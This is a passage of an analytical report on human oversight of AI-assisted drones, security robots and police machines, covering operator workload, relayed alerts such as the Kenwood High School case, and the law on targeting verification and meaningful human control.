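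Some software also helps to recognise the target. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites the ministry as saying that long-range drones identify military equipment during the final approach. In Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda report, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a speaker says the pilot may not even see a target that the AI has found from a kilometre away and marked with a square. If he approves the square without being able to see what is inside it, he is relying on the software's identification. He also has little chance of noticing an error, which makes automation bias especially dangerous.

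The best public evidence on guidance in the last stretch of flight is a state trial that РБК-Україна's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* (2026) reported in September. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed. This suggests progress, because a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade had earlier told Euromaidan Press that the AI guidance his unit tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving targets badly.

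But a company needed only two hits in three attempts to pass. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, so passing gives little indication of exactly how reliable a drone is. The trial also measured whether the drones could follow a target, and did not require them to tell a tank from a tractor. Brave1, the government body that ran the trial with the defence ministry, says hits using AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year. The increase may well reflect how quickly units are adopting the technology, but a count of hits does not show how many drones missed or struck the wrong thing.

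Reports of drones choosing their own targets rest on weaker evidence. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an analysis of wreckage showed that a Russian drone had selected its own target when it killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The article does not name the analysts or explain how they knew the drone had used this ability. It also reports that a Ukrainian brigade uses drones from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat that can pick out targets from a stored database and work with or without a pilot. A developer in Ukraine's National Guard said both sides already had fuller autonomy but did not use it widely (Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*).

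### How many weapons one person can supervise

Requiring an operator's approval for every attack achieves little if he has no time to check. Suppose one operator supervises 12 drones. Each requests approval every 240 seconds, and a proper check takes 40 seconds. His workload, as a multiple of the time he has, is

12 × 40 / 240 = 2

The operator has twice as much work as he can do, so half the requests go unchecked. With six drones, the work fills all his available time (a load of 1), so he can check every request only if he never rests, hesitates or has to deal with two at once.

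If twelve drones make 180 requests an hour, an operator who spends 40 seconds on each can check 90. The design determines what happens to the rest. If a tenth of all requests are for wrong targets and he approves the other 90 without looking, he authorises nine wrong attacks an hour. If the drones treat silence as a refusal, he authorises none of those nine but gives up 81 valid targets, some of which may be about to kill soldiers on his own side. He could also spend only 20 seconds on each request. The log would then show a human decision for every attack, but not how good the checks were.

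Fewer than six drones can still be too many, because requests tend to bunch together. If each drone makes requests at random times, averaging one every 240 seconds, and sends a still picture with each, standard queueing theory gives these results:

| Drones | Load | Average wait before he starts a check | Average age of the picture when he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
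| 4 | 0.67 | 40 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 5 | 0.83 | 100 seconds | 140 seconds |
| 6 | 1 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

With five drones, the operator has time to check everything, but his information is more than two minutes old on average. Live video would give him current information, though he would still answer some requests too late.

Manufacturers are planning for many more drones per operator. Kokhanovskyy's company is developing ALITA, an air defence system in which two people would run 64 interceptor drones and an operator would give the final command for each attack, according to РБК-Украина's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*. If all 64 attacks needed approval in a single raid and each check took ten seconds, two people splitting the checks would need 320 seconds. An interceptor flying at the planned top speed of 450 kilometres an hour covers 40 kilometres in that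 time. The checks may be simpler than those for ground attacks, since many of the targets would be attack drones with nobody aboard. But the company also intends the system to shoot down helicopters, and those checks would need much more care.

### Limits set beforehand

These figures support critics who call the human in such systems a formality. Hawley writes that the US requirement for "positive human control" over air defences can mean little more than having "a warm body" at the control station. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

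Others reply that a commander can exercise control before launch by limiting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, base their version of this argument on mission command, the military practice of giving subordinates an aim, constraints and an acceptable level of risk, then letting them decide how to act. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, consider a fighter pilot in control even when he fires at an aircraft beyond visual range and relies entirely on sensors and computers. They ask whether he made an informed, conscious decision, knew enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to act lawfully, and had proper training and a tested weapon. None of these conditions requires a live view of the target up to impact.

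Limits on how long a drone may attack, and on what, can greatly reduce the danger to civilians. Suppose a civilian vehicle uses a road once every five hours on average, at random times. If a drone may attack any vehicle there for two hours, the chance that at least one civilian vehicle comes along is 33 percent, compared with about 3 percent over ten minutes. If the drone may attack only military trucks, and the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in ten for a military truck, the chance of a wrong target in those ten minutes falls to about 0.3 percent. A commander who chose these limits would have more influence on the outcome than an operator approving 180 requests an hour.

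The calculation depends on how well the weapon can apply each limit. A time limit needs only a clock. A limit on place needs accurate navigation, but the jamming that cuts the radio link can also block satellite signals. An expert quoted by UNN warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. A limit on target type is usually the least certain, because it depends on recognition software that may have to classify vehicles unlike its stored examples.

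The facts used to set the limits can also change. If fighting elsewhere sends refugees down the road, one civilian vehicle every five hours may become one every minute. A human subordinate could see this and stop, which is partly why commanders can give people such freedom. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines satisfy some principles of mission command only in certain contexts. The commander also can't tell the drone about the refugees without a link, so it makes sense to keep the time without one short, especially where civilians might appear.

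The loss of the Tornado shows what can happen when people set limits too loosely. In self-defence, the Patriot battery could attack only what met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, but those criteria were broad enough to include a friendly aircraft coming in to land. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a military starts using a system, and recommends that developers have their design choices certified before they win a contract. Patriot's commanders were able to change how they used their system less than two weeks after the loss, but they added their new safeguard to software that, in Hawley's account, still fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

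## Security robots and police drones under remote supervision

A Patriot crew both sees the alert and fires the missile. With a security robot, the person who sees the alert is usually not the one who decides whether to use force, and the two may never speak to each other. Suppose a robot is patrolling a car park at night when its software marks a moving shape as an intruder. An operator in a distant control room receives the alert with a few seconds of video from one low camera. The operator calls a guard or a police dispatcher, who condenses the call into a sentence for the nearest patrol car. The officers who arrive may have only that sentence when they decide whether to draw their guns.

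Many of these robots only observe. In March 2026 the Chacao district of Caracas introduced two robotic dogs that send live images to its command centre, according to Africanews' *Venezuela deploys robotic dogs for patrols in Caracas* (2026). Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026) describes a driverless police vehicle that looks for wanted faces, street fights and bladed weapons and automatically alerts the operations room. Officers steer other police robots and drones by remote control, and a few machines can apply force themselves. Even an unarmed robot can lead to the use of force, because its alert may bring armed officers.

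The chain can also fail at the start, when a call for help doesn't reach the police. *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (NBC News, 2019) reports that when a fight broke out in a park in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, in 2019, a woman ran to the patrol robot and pressed its emergency button repeatedly. The robot only told her to step out of the way. According to Business Insider, the police chief said his department was still testing the robot and that the button called its manufacturer, Knightscope, rather than the police. The woman dialled 911 herself. Someone who pressed the button once and walked away would probably have believed that the police were coming.

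### What "the robot detected an intruder" leaves out

Suppose a robot has 10,000 encounters with people, of whom two are intruders. Its detector catches 95 percent of intruders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The expected number of alerts is

0.95 × 2 + 0.01 × 9,998 ≈ 1.9 + 100 ≈ 102

Only about 2 of the 102 alerts are real, even though the detector isn't bad. An alert makes it over 90 times more probable that the person is an intruder, but this raises the probability only from 0.02 percent to about 2 percent.

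The monitor's job is to cancel false alarms. For example, monitors might pass on 90 percent of real alerts whatever their view, but cancel 90 percent of false ones when the view is clear and only half when it is poor.

| Who passes on the report | Reports | Of these, real | Chance that a report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 102 | 1.9 | 2% |
| Monitor with a poor view | 52 | 1.7 | 3% |
| Monitor with a clear view | 12 | 1.7 | 15% |

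In all three rows, the next person may hear the same words, "the robot detected an intruder". A dispatcher who knows nothing about the other alerts will probably imagine somebody climbing a fence. A monitor who saw only the picture that misled the software gives false corroboration by adding that the control room has confirmed the alert.

The monitor could instead say that the robot flagged one person by the rear gate at 02:10, that the video shows no face or tools, and that about one in seven such reports involves an intruder. This takes a few seconds longer, but it gives the officers a reason to check without leading them to expect a burglar.

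The "one in seven" figure has to come from the site's own records because it depends on how many people are intruders. If 200 of the 10,000 people were intruders, about two-thirds of the same detector's alerts would be correct before a monitor checked them.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

One of the best-documented failures of an alert chain began with fixed cameras, but the later steps were the same as they would be for a robot. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, which searches school camera footage for guns, flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had been holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland.

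Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* gives a timeline of the incident. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a school-safety facilitator with the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal told the school's police officer about the alert, and the officer called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen said officers pointed guns at him, told him to kneel and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

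The principal had not seen the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could cause a person to overlook the text cancelling the alert, which may have contributed to the principal missing it. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

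The report also became more certain as people relayed it. The software had flagged something that resembled a gun, but the patrol officers were told about a person with a weapon, though nobody had added any evidence. In the call, the principal passed on an alert that three people had already rejected.

Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. The school system says principals get these alerts only for awareness, but anyone who receives one can act on it. Each extra recipient is also another person who might miss the cancellation. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. WMAR reports that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

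The cause of the alert is disputed. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen is Black, and his family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none in the software, but that finding did not cover the principal's decision to alert the authorities. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have done so if the boys had been white.

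Staff had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. On 7 November 2025, police searched another school in the county, Parkville High, after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database. The software can also miss a real gun, so staff can't take the absence of an alert as a sign of safety. In January 2025, a student killed a girl and then himself at Antioch High School in Nashville. Omnilert failed to detect his weapon because of where he was in relation to the cameras, according to GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025).

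### Drones that arrive before the police

Drones can let patrol officers see the scene of an emergency call for themselves, so that they depend less on a dispatcher's summary. In a "drone as first responder" programme, a drone takes off from a rooftop in response to a call and often arrives before a patrol car. Fernández writes in *Called 911?* that New York's drones fly themselves to selected calls, including alerts from the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, and stream video to the phones of officers on their way.

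In Cincinnati, drone operators also listen to emergency calls as they come in. At a session sponsored by the drone maker Skydio, Kristen Cosgrove, the police department's chief of staff, said officers were called off 21 percent of the time (Police1, *The hidden return on DFR*, 2026). This figure shows how much work the drones save, but not how often operators were right to call an officer off. If two cars have collided and driven away, the operator can tell from the video that no officer is needed there. A silent emergency call is harder to judge, because the person in trouble may be indoors.

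A drone's video can also make a weak alert seem stronger. If ShotSpotter reports gunfire and the drone then shows a man running, officers may think they have found the gunman. But bystanders also run from gunfire, so his running is weak evidence that he fired.

The benefit of drones is much clearer in searches. A drone found a missing 82-year-old man in Minneapolis in nine minutes, after officers and a police dog had looked for him for about three and a half hours, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis police highlight missing person found by drone*. The police cited the case in July 2026 when they asked the city council for a trial of first-responder drones, but some residents objected to the surveillance.

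Live video of a protest or riot may make it harder for a commander at headquarters to leave tactical decisions to the officers on the street. Police1's *Belfast's public order model offers lessons for police leaders* (2026) praises the Northern Irish police for keeping senior commanders out of those decisions during riots that June. Its author was visiting alongside specialists from a drone company. In Los Angeles in 2020, senior officers had to turn up in person to contradict the incident commander, but with a drone feed they could do so from their desks.

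### Police machines that use force

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, shot dead five police officers in Dallas and then took refuge in a community college. Police negotiated with him by telephone for several hours, then killed him with a pound of C4 explosive carried by a remote-controlled robot. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018), this was the first time a US police department had used a robot this way. The police chief, David Brown, said he made the decision because negotiations had failed. In DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016), he pointed out that Johnson had already killed officers.

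Brown knew much more about Johnson than Cressida Dick knew about the man on the bus, because police had spoken to Johnson for hours and knew what he had done. It was harder to judge whether they had to kill him when they did. A grand jury considered whether the force was reasonable in the circumstances, as KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting* reports, and declined to bring charges in January 2018. But the authorities withheld the transcripts of the negotiations, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018), so outsiders could not judge whether police had anything left to try. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union worried that police would overuse such force once it became cheap and easy.

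San Francisco debated a general policy for such cases in 2022. A California law, AB 481, had required police to list their military equipment and its uses (Symon, *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots*, 2022). On 29 November, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances. The police chief called this a last resort (San Francisco Police Department, *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots*, 2022). After a week of protests, the board voted unanimously on 6 December to ban such use temporarily and sent the question back to a committee (Associated Press, *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now*, 2022).

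Also in 2022, the Israeli army installed a remotely operated turret above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the West Bank. According to VICE's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*, it could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it was examining such systems for dispersing crowds and that they did not include remote control of live fire. In November, The Independent reported that soldiers inside a guard tower could fire at selected targets by touching a button. The turret protected the soldiers from stones, but they were close to the crowd and may still have been able to see the wider scene. The Palestinian activist Issa Amro said residents feared that someone might misuse or hack the weapon and that nobody would be held accountable.

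Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun gun, planned to put remotely operated drones armed with Tasers in schools to stop shootings. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced the project in June 2022, less than ten days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says they objected to the plan to station the drones in places likely to be attacked and surround those places with live surveillance cameras. PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* reports that Axon then halted the project, which Smith had defended as a way to save lives. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon later bought a military drone maker.

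### Remote pilots in schools

Four years later, another company put a similar idea into practice. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Deltona High School in Florida had drones that pilots in Austin, Texas, can fly at an attacker. The drones carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. The system, called Campus Guardian Angel, has never been used in a real shooting.

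Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes the operations room. When somebody in the school presses a panic button, one team member tracks the suspect and another chooses the best views from the school's cameras. A tactical commander works alongside the pilots, and four liaisons talk to police, teachers and the people who raised the alarm. The team aims to respond in 5 seconds, reach the attacker in 15 and incapacitate him within 60.

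The room's staff have more sources than Room 1600 had at Stockwell and can see the video directly, but they have very little time to resolve a contradiction. If a deputy in plain clothes runs towards the shots with a gun in his hand, someone has to tell the pilot who he is before the drone reaches him. Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?* reports that the local sheriff's office has practised with the company's pilots, including communicating with deputies at the school. One anonymous reader quoted there compared the pilots' view to looking through a straw, and another said that the demonstrations had not shown halls full of panicking children.

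Roebuck reports that the company asks the police for permission to use force but will not wait for it in an emergency. Since the system exists for emergencies, a pilot may well use force before the police can approve it. The police would have only a veto, as in Lena Trabucco's drone example, although here a human pilot makes the decision if the police do not.

According to Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), if an armed student has not started shooting, operators can talk to him by two-way radio and try to persuade him to put the gun down. If he is shooting, they go straight to ramming him or spraying him with gel. This distinction makes sense, but the operators need to know which situation they are facing, and all they can learn from a panic button is that somebody is afraid.

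### The law on police force and on AI oversight

International standards allow police to use force only when it is necessary (nothing milder would work) and proportionate to the harm it is meant to prevent. The United Nations' 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms permit intentional lethal use of firearms only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in Graham v. Connor (1989) that police force must be objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene.

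These rules have to allow for mistakes. In the case brought by Jean Charles de Menezes's cousin, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the officers honestly and genuinely believed that force was necessary, even though they were mistaken. The law can therefore excuse the last person in a chain for acting on bad information, but this doesn't settle who should answer for that information.

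Remote control makes the American test harder to apply because the pilot is not on the scene. A pilot in Austin may see more of a school through its cameras than a deputy in one corridor, but he is in no danger. A deputy who mistakes a phone for a gun can say he feared for his life. A remote pilot could justify force only by the danger to other people, so he should be able to wait longer when nobody else is at risk. The same reasoning applied in Dallas, where a robot let the officers stay behind cover. Brown's decision was easier to defend if Johnson could still have shot somebody from where he was.

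The European Union's AI Act has a more specific rule for software. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor, interpret and override them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or another biometric feature, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that the law can waive this requirement for some police uses if it would be disproportionate.

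None of this applies yet to police systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the original start date of 2 August 2026. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including law enforcement, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already in use by then falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply regardless.

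Annex III covers only some police technology, including remote facial recognition and software that assesses evidence or the risk that a person will offend. A robot that scanned faces as Dubai's does would therefore count as high-risk in the EU, though police might not be allowed to use it, because the Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. Software that only looks for guns or movement is probably not on the list, and the Act does not cover a drone that a person flies without AI. Being a machine does not by itself bring a robot under the full high-risk rules, because the EU has moved machinery out of that regime and will regulate its AI through separate machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

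Article 14 might not have prevented the armed response at Kenwood even if it had applied there, because it mainly covers the people who oversee the system itself. People reviewed the alert, overrode the software and cancelled the alert within two minutes. The failure came afterwards, when the principal relayed the alert without the cancellation.

American limits on armed robots are patchy. California's AB 481 requires police to disclose their equipment and seek approval for its use, but does not forbid them to arm a robot. A 2015 North Dakota law bans lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones. Some manufacturers also set limits. Boston Dynamics prohibits buyers from weaponising its Spot robots. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement plans to buy $1 million to $2 million worth of them, according to FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*. Patrick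 Eddington of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, told FedScoop that such a ban offers almost no protection during an operation, because the person with the controller could still misuse the robot and the courts could act only afterwards.

### Whether distance helps

Supporters of police robots argue that distance protects officers and gives them time. In Sacramento County, deputies were trying to arrest a man they had earlier seen with a firearm. He was hiding in a garage and had stopped answering negotiators. A drone's camera showed him on the floor with a knife in one hand and the other hand hidden, so the pilot attached a magnet to the drone and pulled the knife away before deputies went in. Police1's *From rescues to SWAT standoffs*, which a police technology company sponsored, describes this and other successes. Such a list can't show how often drones fail, but it's hard to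 see how sending deputies straight into the garage would have been safer for anyone.

Police in Sacramento had time because the man was alone. In a school shooting, the pilot's distance keeps him safe but doesn't protect the children, who may die while he tries to understand what he is seeing. The reason to act quickly is strongest in that situation, but the danger of hitting the wrong person is also greatest.

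The main objection to remote operation is that operators lose context and the chance to talk to people. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, told Straight Arrow that school drones involve many variables and a high risk of unintended consequences. Cameras and loudspeakers can restore some of what operators lose. Nottinghamshire Police in England planned to test a robot dog with several cameras and a loudspeaker for speaking to suspects, according to Biometric Update's *UK police force to test robot dog equipped with AI analytics*. But a frightened person may not understand a voice from a machine, or may not believe that a police officer is speaking.

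Officers who are there in person don't always talk to someone first either. At Kenwood, they were close enough to ask Allen what he was holding, but by his account they got out of their cars with guns pointed at him. A drone might have shown them a boy sitting with his teammates before they arrived. It might also have shown his hand from the same misleading angle, and the pilot would have needed to know that three people had already looked at that image and cancelled the alert.

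## What law and policy require a decision-maker to know

Police law mostly judges an officer's belief after he has acted, while the law of armed conflict also governs what people must find out beforehand. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that its targets are not civilians or civilian objects. Breeze (2023) notes that the British military manual repeats this duty, and describes it as customary international law, which also binds states not party to the Protocol, such as the United States.

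### What counts as checking a target

The law allows a decision-maker to rely on relayed information without seeing the target. A scout's report, a photograph or a database entry can all form part of a check. How much checking the law requires depends on the time and resources available. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute, while the planners of the strike on the school in Minab had days to check a fixed target.

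Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of that strike, argues that target data must at least be reasonably current. It finds the use of records years out of date hard to reconcile with the "everything feasible" standard, since anyone could see from unclassified satellite images that the building was a school.

What is feasible also depends on decisions governments make in peacetime, such as how many analysts to employ. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a target record with a recent image. Checking 1,000 fixed targets then takes 500 hours. Fifty analysts could finish in one ten-hour shift, while five would need ten shifts. Article 57 does not specify how many analysts a government should employ.

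Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the duty to verify targets applies to the particular person or object under attack. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether his sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van. On this reading, an officer who approves attacks on a class of vehicles has not yet verified any target, and the weapon's recognition software has to do it during the attack. Similarly, a reviewer who confirms that an old database record lists a building as a barracks has not checked the building itself, as the duty requires.

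Article 57 also leaves open how sure an attacker has to be. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that states may start to treat probabilities from software as substitutes for legal assessment. An officer who relies on such a probability would at least need to know whether engineers had tested the software in similar conditions.

Another article of the Protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a school or a house is in military use to presume that it is not. This protects civilians only if the person who decides knows about the doubt. An officer whose screen showed a naval facility at Minab did not know there was a school there, and so had no doubt about its use. Relaying information without its uncertainty can therefore remove a legal protection, even if no one intends it.

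### Judging a commander on what he knew

In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops destroy houses across northern Norway as they retreated, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. The pursuit did not come. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge in 1948, although it convicted him of other crimes. The judges saw in hindsight that the destruction had been unnecessary, but held that they had to judge his decision by how the situation had appeared to him at the time.

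The modern version of the Rendulic rule is stricter in that commanders can't defend a decision by citing the report they had if they could easily have obtained a better one. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them from all sources.

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was an early test of how this applies to relayed information. American planners meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency but got its location wrong, and none of the databases they checked had the embassy's correct address. Three people died. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew was not responsible, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought that senior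 leaders should not face criminal charges, because the CIA had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others.

The committee was fair to each person, but its reasoning means that a long enough chain can leave nobody criminally responsible. It could also reward ignorance, since a commander is easier to excuse if his staff remove every doubt before a report reaches him. The committee partly addressed this by saying that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. A commander whose staff routinely filter out doubts may have failed in that duty, even if every report he receives looks certain. But the committee added that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate if they fail a few times.

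### When a mistake becomes a crime

Whether a report excuses the person who acts on it depends mainly on what he knew about its weaknesses and whether he could have checked it. The table simplifies the position:

| The decision-maker's situation | Breach of the duty to verify? | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| The report seemed sound and he had no time or means to check it | Probably not | No |
| The report seemed sound, but he neglected a check he could have made | Probably | Generally not |
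| He knew of a substantial risk that the target was civilian, and attacked without making a check he could have made | Yes | Disputed |
| He knew the target was civilian | Yes | Yes |

The Patriot crew probably did nothing unlawful, since they sent a friend-or-foe query and had little time for anything else. The air warfare adviser on Vincennes, who did not check the airliner's altitude, is harder to excuse. He was in the middle of a battle, but looking at one's own screen is one of the most feasible checks. The captain had a better excuse because he relied on the adviser.

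Courts have taken different views of recklessness. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that an attack on civilians could count as wilful if the attacker was reckless, but not if he was negligent. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge.

### The legal findings on Minab

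Both Just Security and the UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not done enough to verify the target at Minab, but they disagree about how serious the failure was. Just Security considers a war crimes case unlikely to succeed, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school. The mission thought the failure went beyond negligence. It found that the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in the Straits Times.

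The disagreement is partly about law, since the mission treated recklessness as enough for a war crime while Just Security applied the Rome Statute's test. They also had different evidence, as Just Security relied on a preliminary military inquiry, and its analysis does not address CNN's July report that senior commanders had bypassed software alerts about old records.

Those alerts are the strongest public evidence of recklessness, but they may not be enough. A commander who saw one knew the record was old, but not that the building had become a school. In the earlier example of 1,000 old target records, each seven-year-old record has only about a 1 in 380 chance of being for a place full of civilians. A lawyer defending the commander could call that a small risk, even though the list as a whole probably contains such a place. The mission's finding concerned the school itself, so a court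 would probably ask what commanders had learned about that site.

The US mission in Geneva did not immediately respond to the finding, according to The Straits Times. American officials had previously said that their operations complied with the law of armed conflict, and in June President Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. His denial of intent does not address the UN mission's accusation of recklessness.

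According to Just Security, dereliction of duty under American military law offers a more realistic route to individual accountability. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member knew, or should have known, of a duty such as updating a record and culpably failed to perform it, but would not need to prove intent to hit a school. Even this could be difficult, because several reviewers missed the change and each could blame the others. The commanders who bypassed the alerts may also have had the authority to do so, since a target with a warning reportedly needed only a senior officer's approval.

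Just Security also doubts that prosecutors could hold senior commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes. It describes the test as knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but the Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors. A military commander can be liable if he should have known about the crimes. This lower standard makes little difference here, because a subordinate must first have committed a crime, and an analyst who honestly relied on an outdated record probably has not.

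Just Security reports three strikes on the school, and says that after the first one the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and telephoned parents. The second missile hit that room. If the people running the strike had learned what the first missile hit, and could still have stopped the others, the case against them would be much stronger. The public evidence does not show whether they knew what it had hit.

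### Control over each attack

Criminal law deals with such failures afterwards, while proposals for meaningful human control are meant to prevent them. The campaign group Article 36 wants people to have adequate information about each attack before it happens. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) similarly want human control to promote accountability and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives and property.

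They identify two practical problems. One is the quality of human involvement, which depends on training and design. The other, which they consider more important, is deciding which powers only a human may exercise in the last interaction with a weapon before it uses force. For example, an operator might have the exclusive power to choose a target, or only the power to veto the software's choice.

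This account requires the operator to know the most. Before each attack, someone close to the weapon has to know what the target is and who is near it. A drone pilot with live video may be able to meet this requirement. A sailor who launches a cruise missile at coordinates from another headquarters usually can't, unless the planners send him recent images and their reasons for choosing the target. This would at least give one more person a chance to object. If he receives only the target's official label, his approval is not a further check on the target.

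### Control across the organisation

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that abstract ideas about supervision are of little use if they ignore how armed forces work. Control is spread across the targeting process, from the commander who sets the aims to the analysts, lawyers and weapons planners who prepare an attack. A sailor who takes part in the attack does not need to know everything if the others have done their part properly.

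*Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes defining meaningful human control as the control needed for responsible command. It starts from the premise that commanders already do not directly control every action taken in their name. Hepworth and colleagues' 2026 proposal for "meaningful human command", based on mission command, also relies on a commander setting an aim and limits in advance.

On this view, each person must get the right information in time to do their part of the work. The commander also needs reports back, since he cannot correct subordinates or machines without knowing what they did. This view describes real operations better than a requirement that one operator understand everything. It would also direct attention to the database that failed at Minab well before anyone launched a missile.

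Its weakness is that an organisation can appear in control even when nobody has checked the essential fact, as at Minab. A workable version would have to name the person responsible for confirming what a target is now, and give that person the power to delay the attack.

### The view that existing law is enough

Other governments see no need for a new standard. In September 2026 Türkiye's delegation to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons said that references to control and human judgment created no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. According to a United Nations transcript, it added that these references should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia has argued that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes.

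Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the US delegation at the March talks rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. American officials argue that existing law already requires human judgment about who is a civilian, how much harm an attack may cause and what precautions to take. They also think a fixed standard could put their forces at a disadvantage. A ship defending itself against drones may need less human input for each shot than a drone searching for targets in a city.

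On this account, the decision-maker must do everything feasible to verify the target, using the information reasonably available. This duty already covers old and inaccurate records, and Just Security concluded that the United States had broken this existing rule. A government can reasonably argue that Minab shows a failure to obey the law rather than a gap in it.

But the feasibility standard gives planners little guidance before an attack, and it can weaken under pressure. The Lieber Institute cites accounts from Gaza that Israeli personnel spent 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender, which reportedly had a 10 percent error rate. At that speed, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours, and about 100 would be wrong if the reviewer caught none of the errors. The Israeli army has disputed such accounts and described Lavender as a database for analysts.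 If the accounts are right, a person decided on each target, and supporters of the flexible standard would need to explain why 20 seconds was or wasn't enough.

### The US directive

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials have left "appropriate" open so that the level can vary between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

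The directive applies from design through to use. It covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, as well as nonlethal force (copy annotated by CNAS, 2023). It calls for realistic testing, legal reviews, and displays that trained operators can readily understand and that show the system's status. The Lieber Institute interprets it as requiring that people be able to intervene and override when necessary. The directive's definitions are looser, because they treat weapons that an operator can override as only one type of autonomous weapon.

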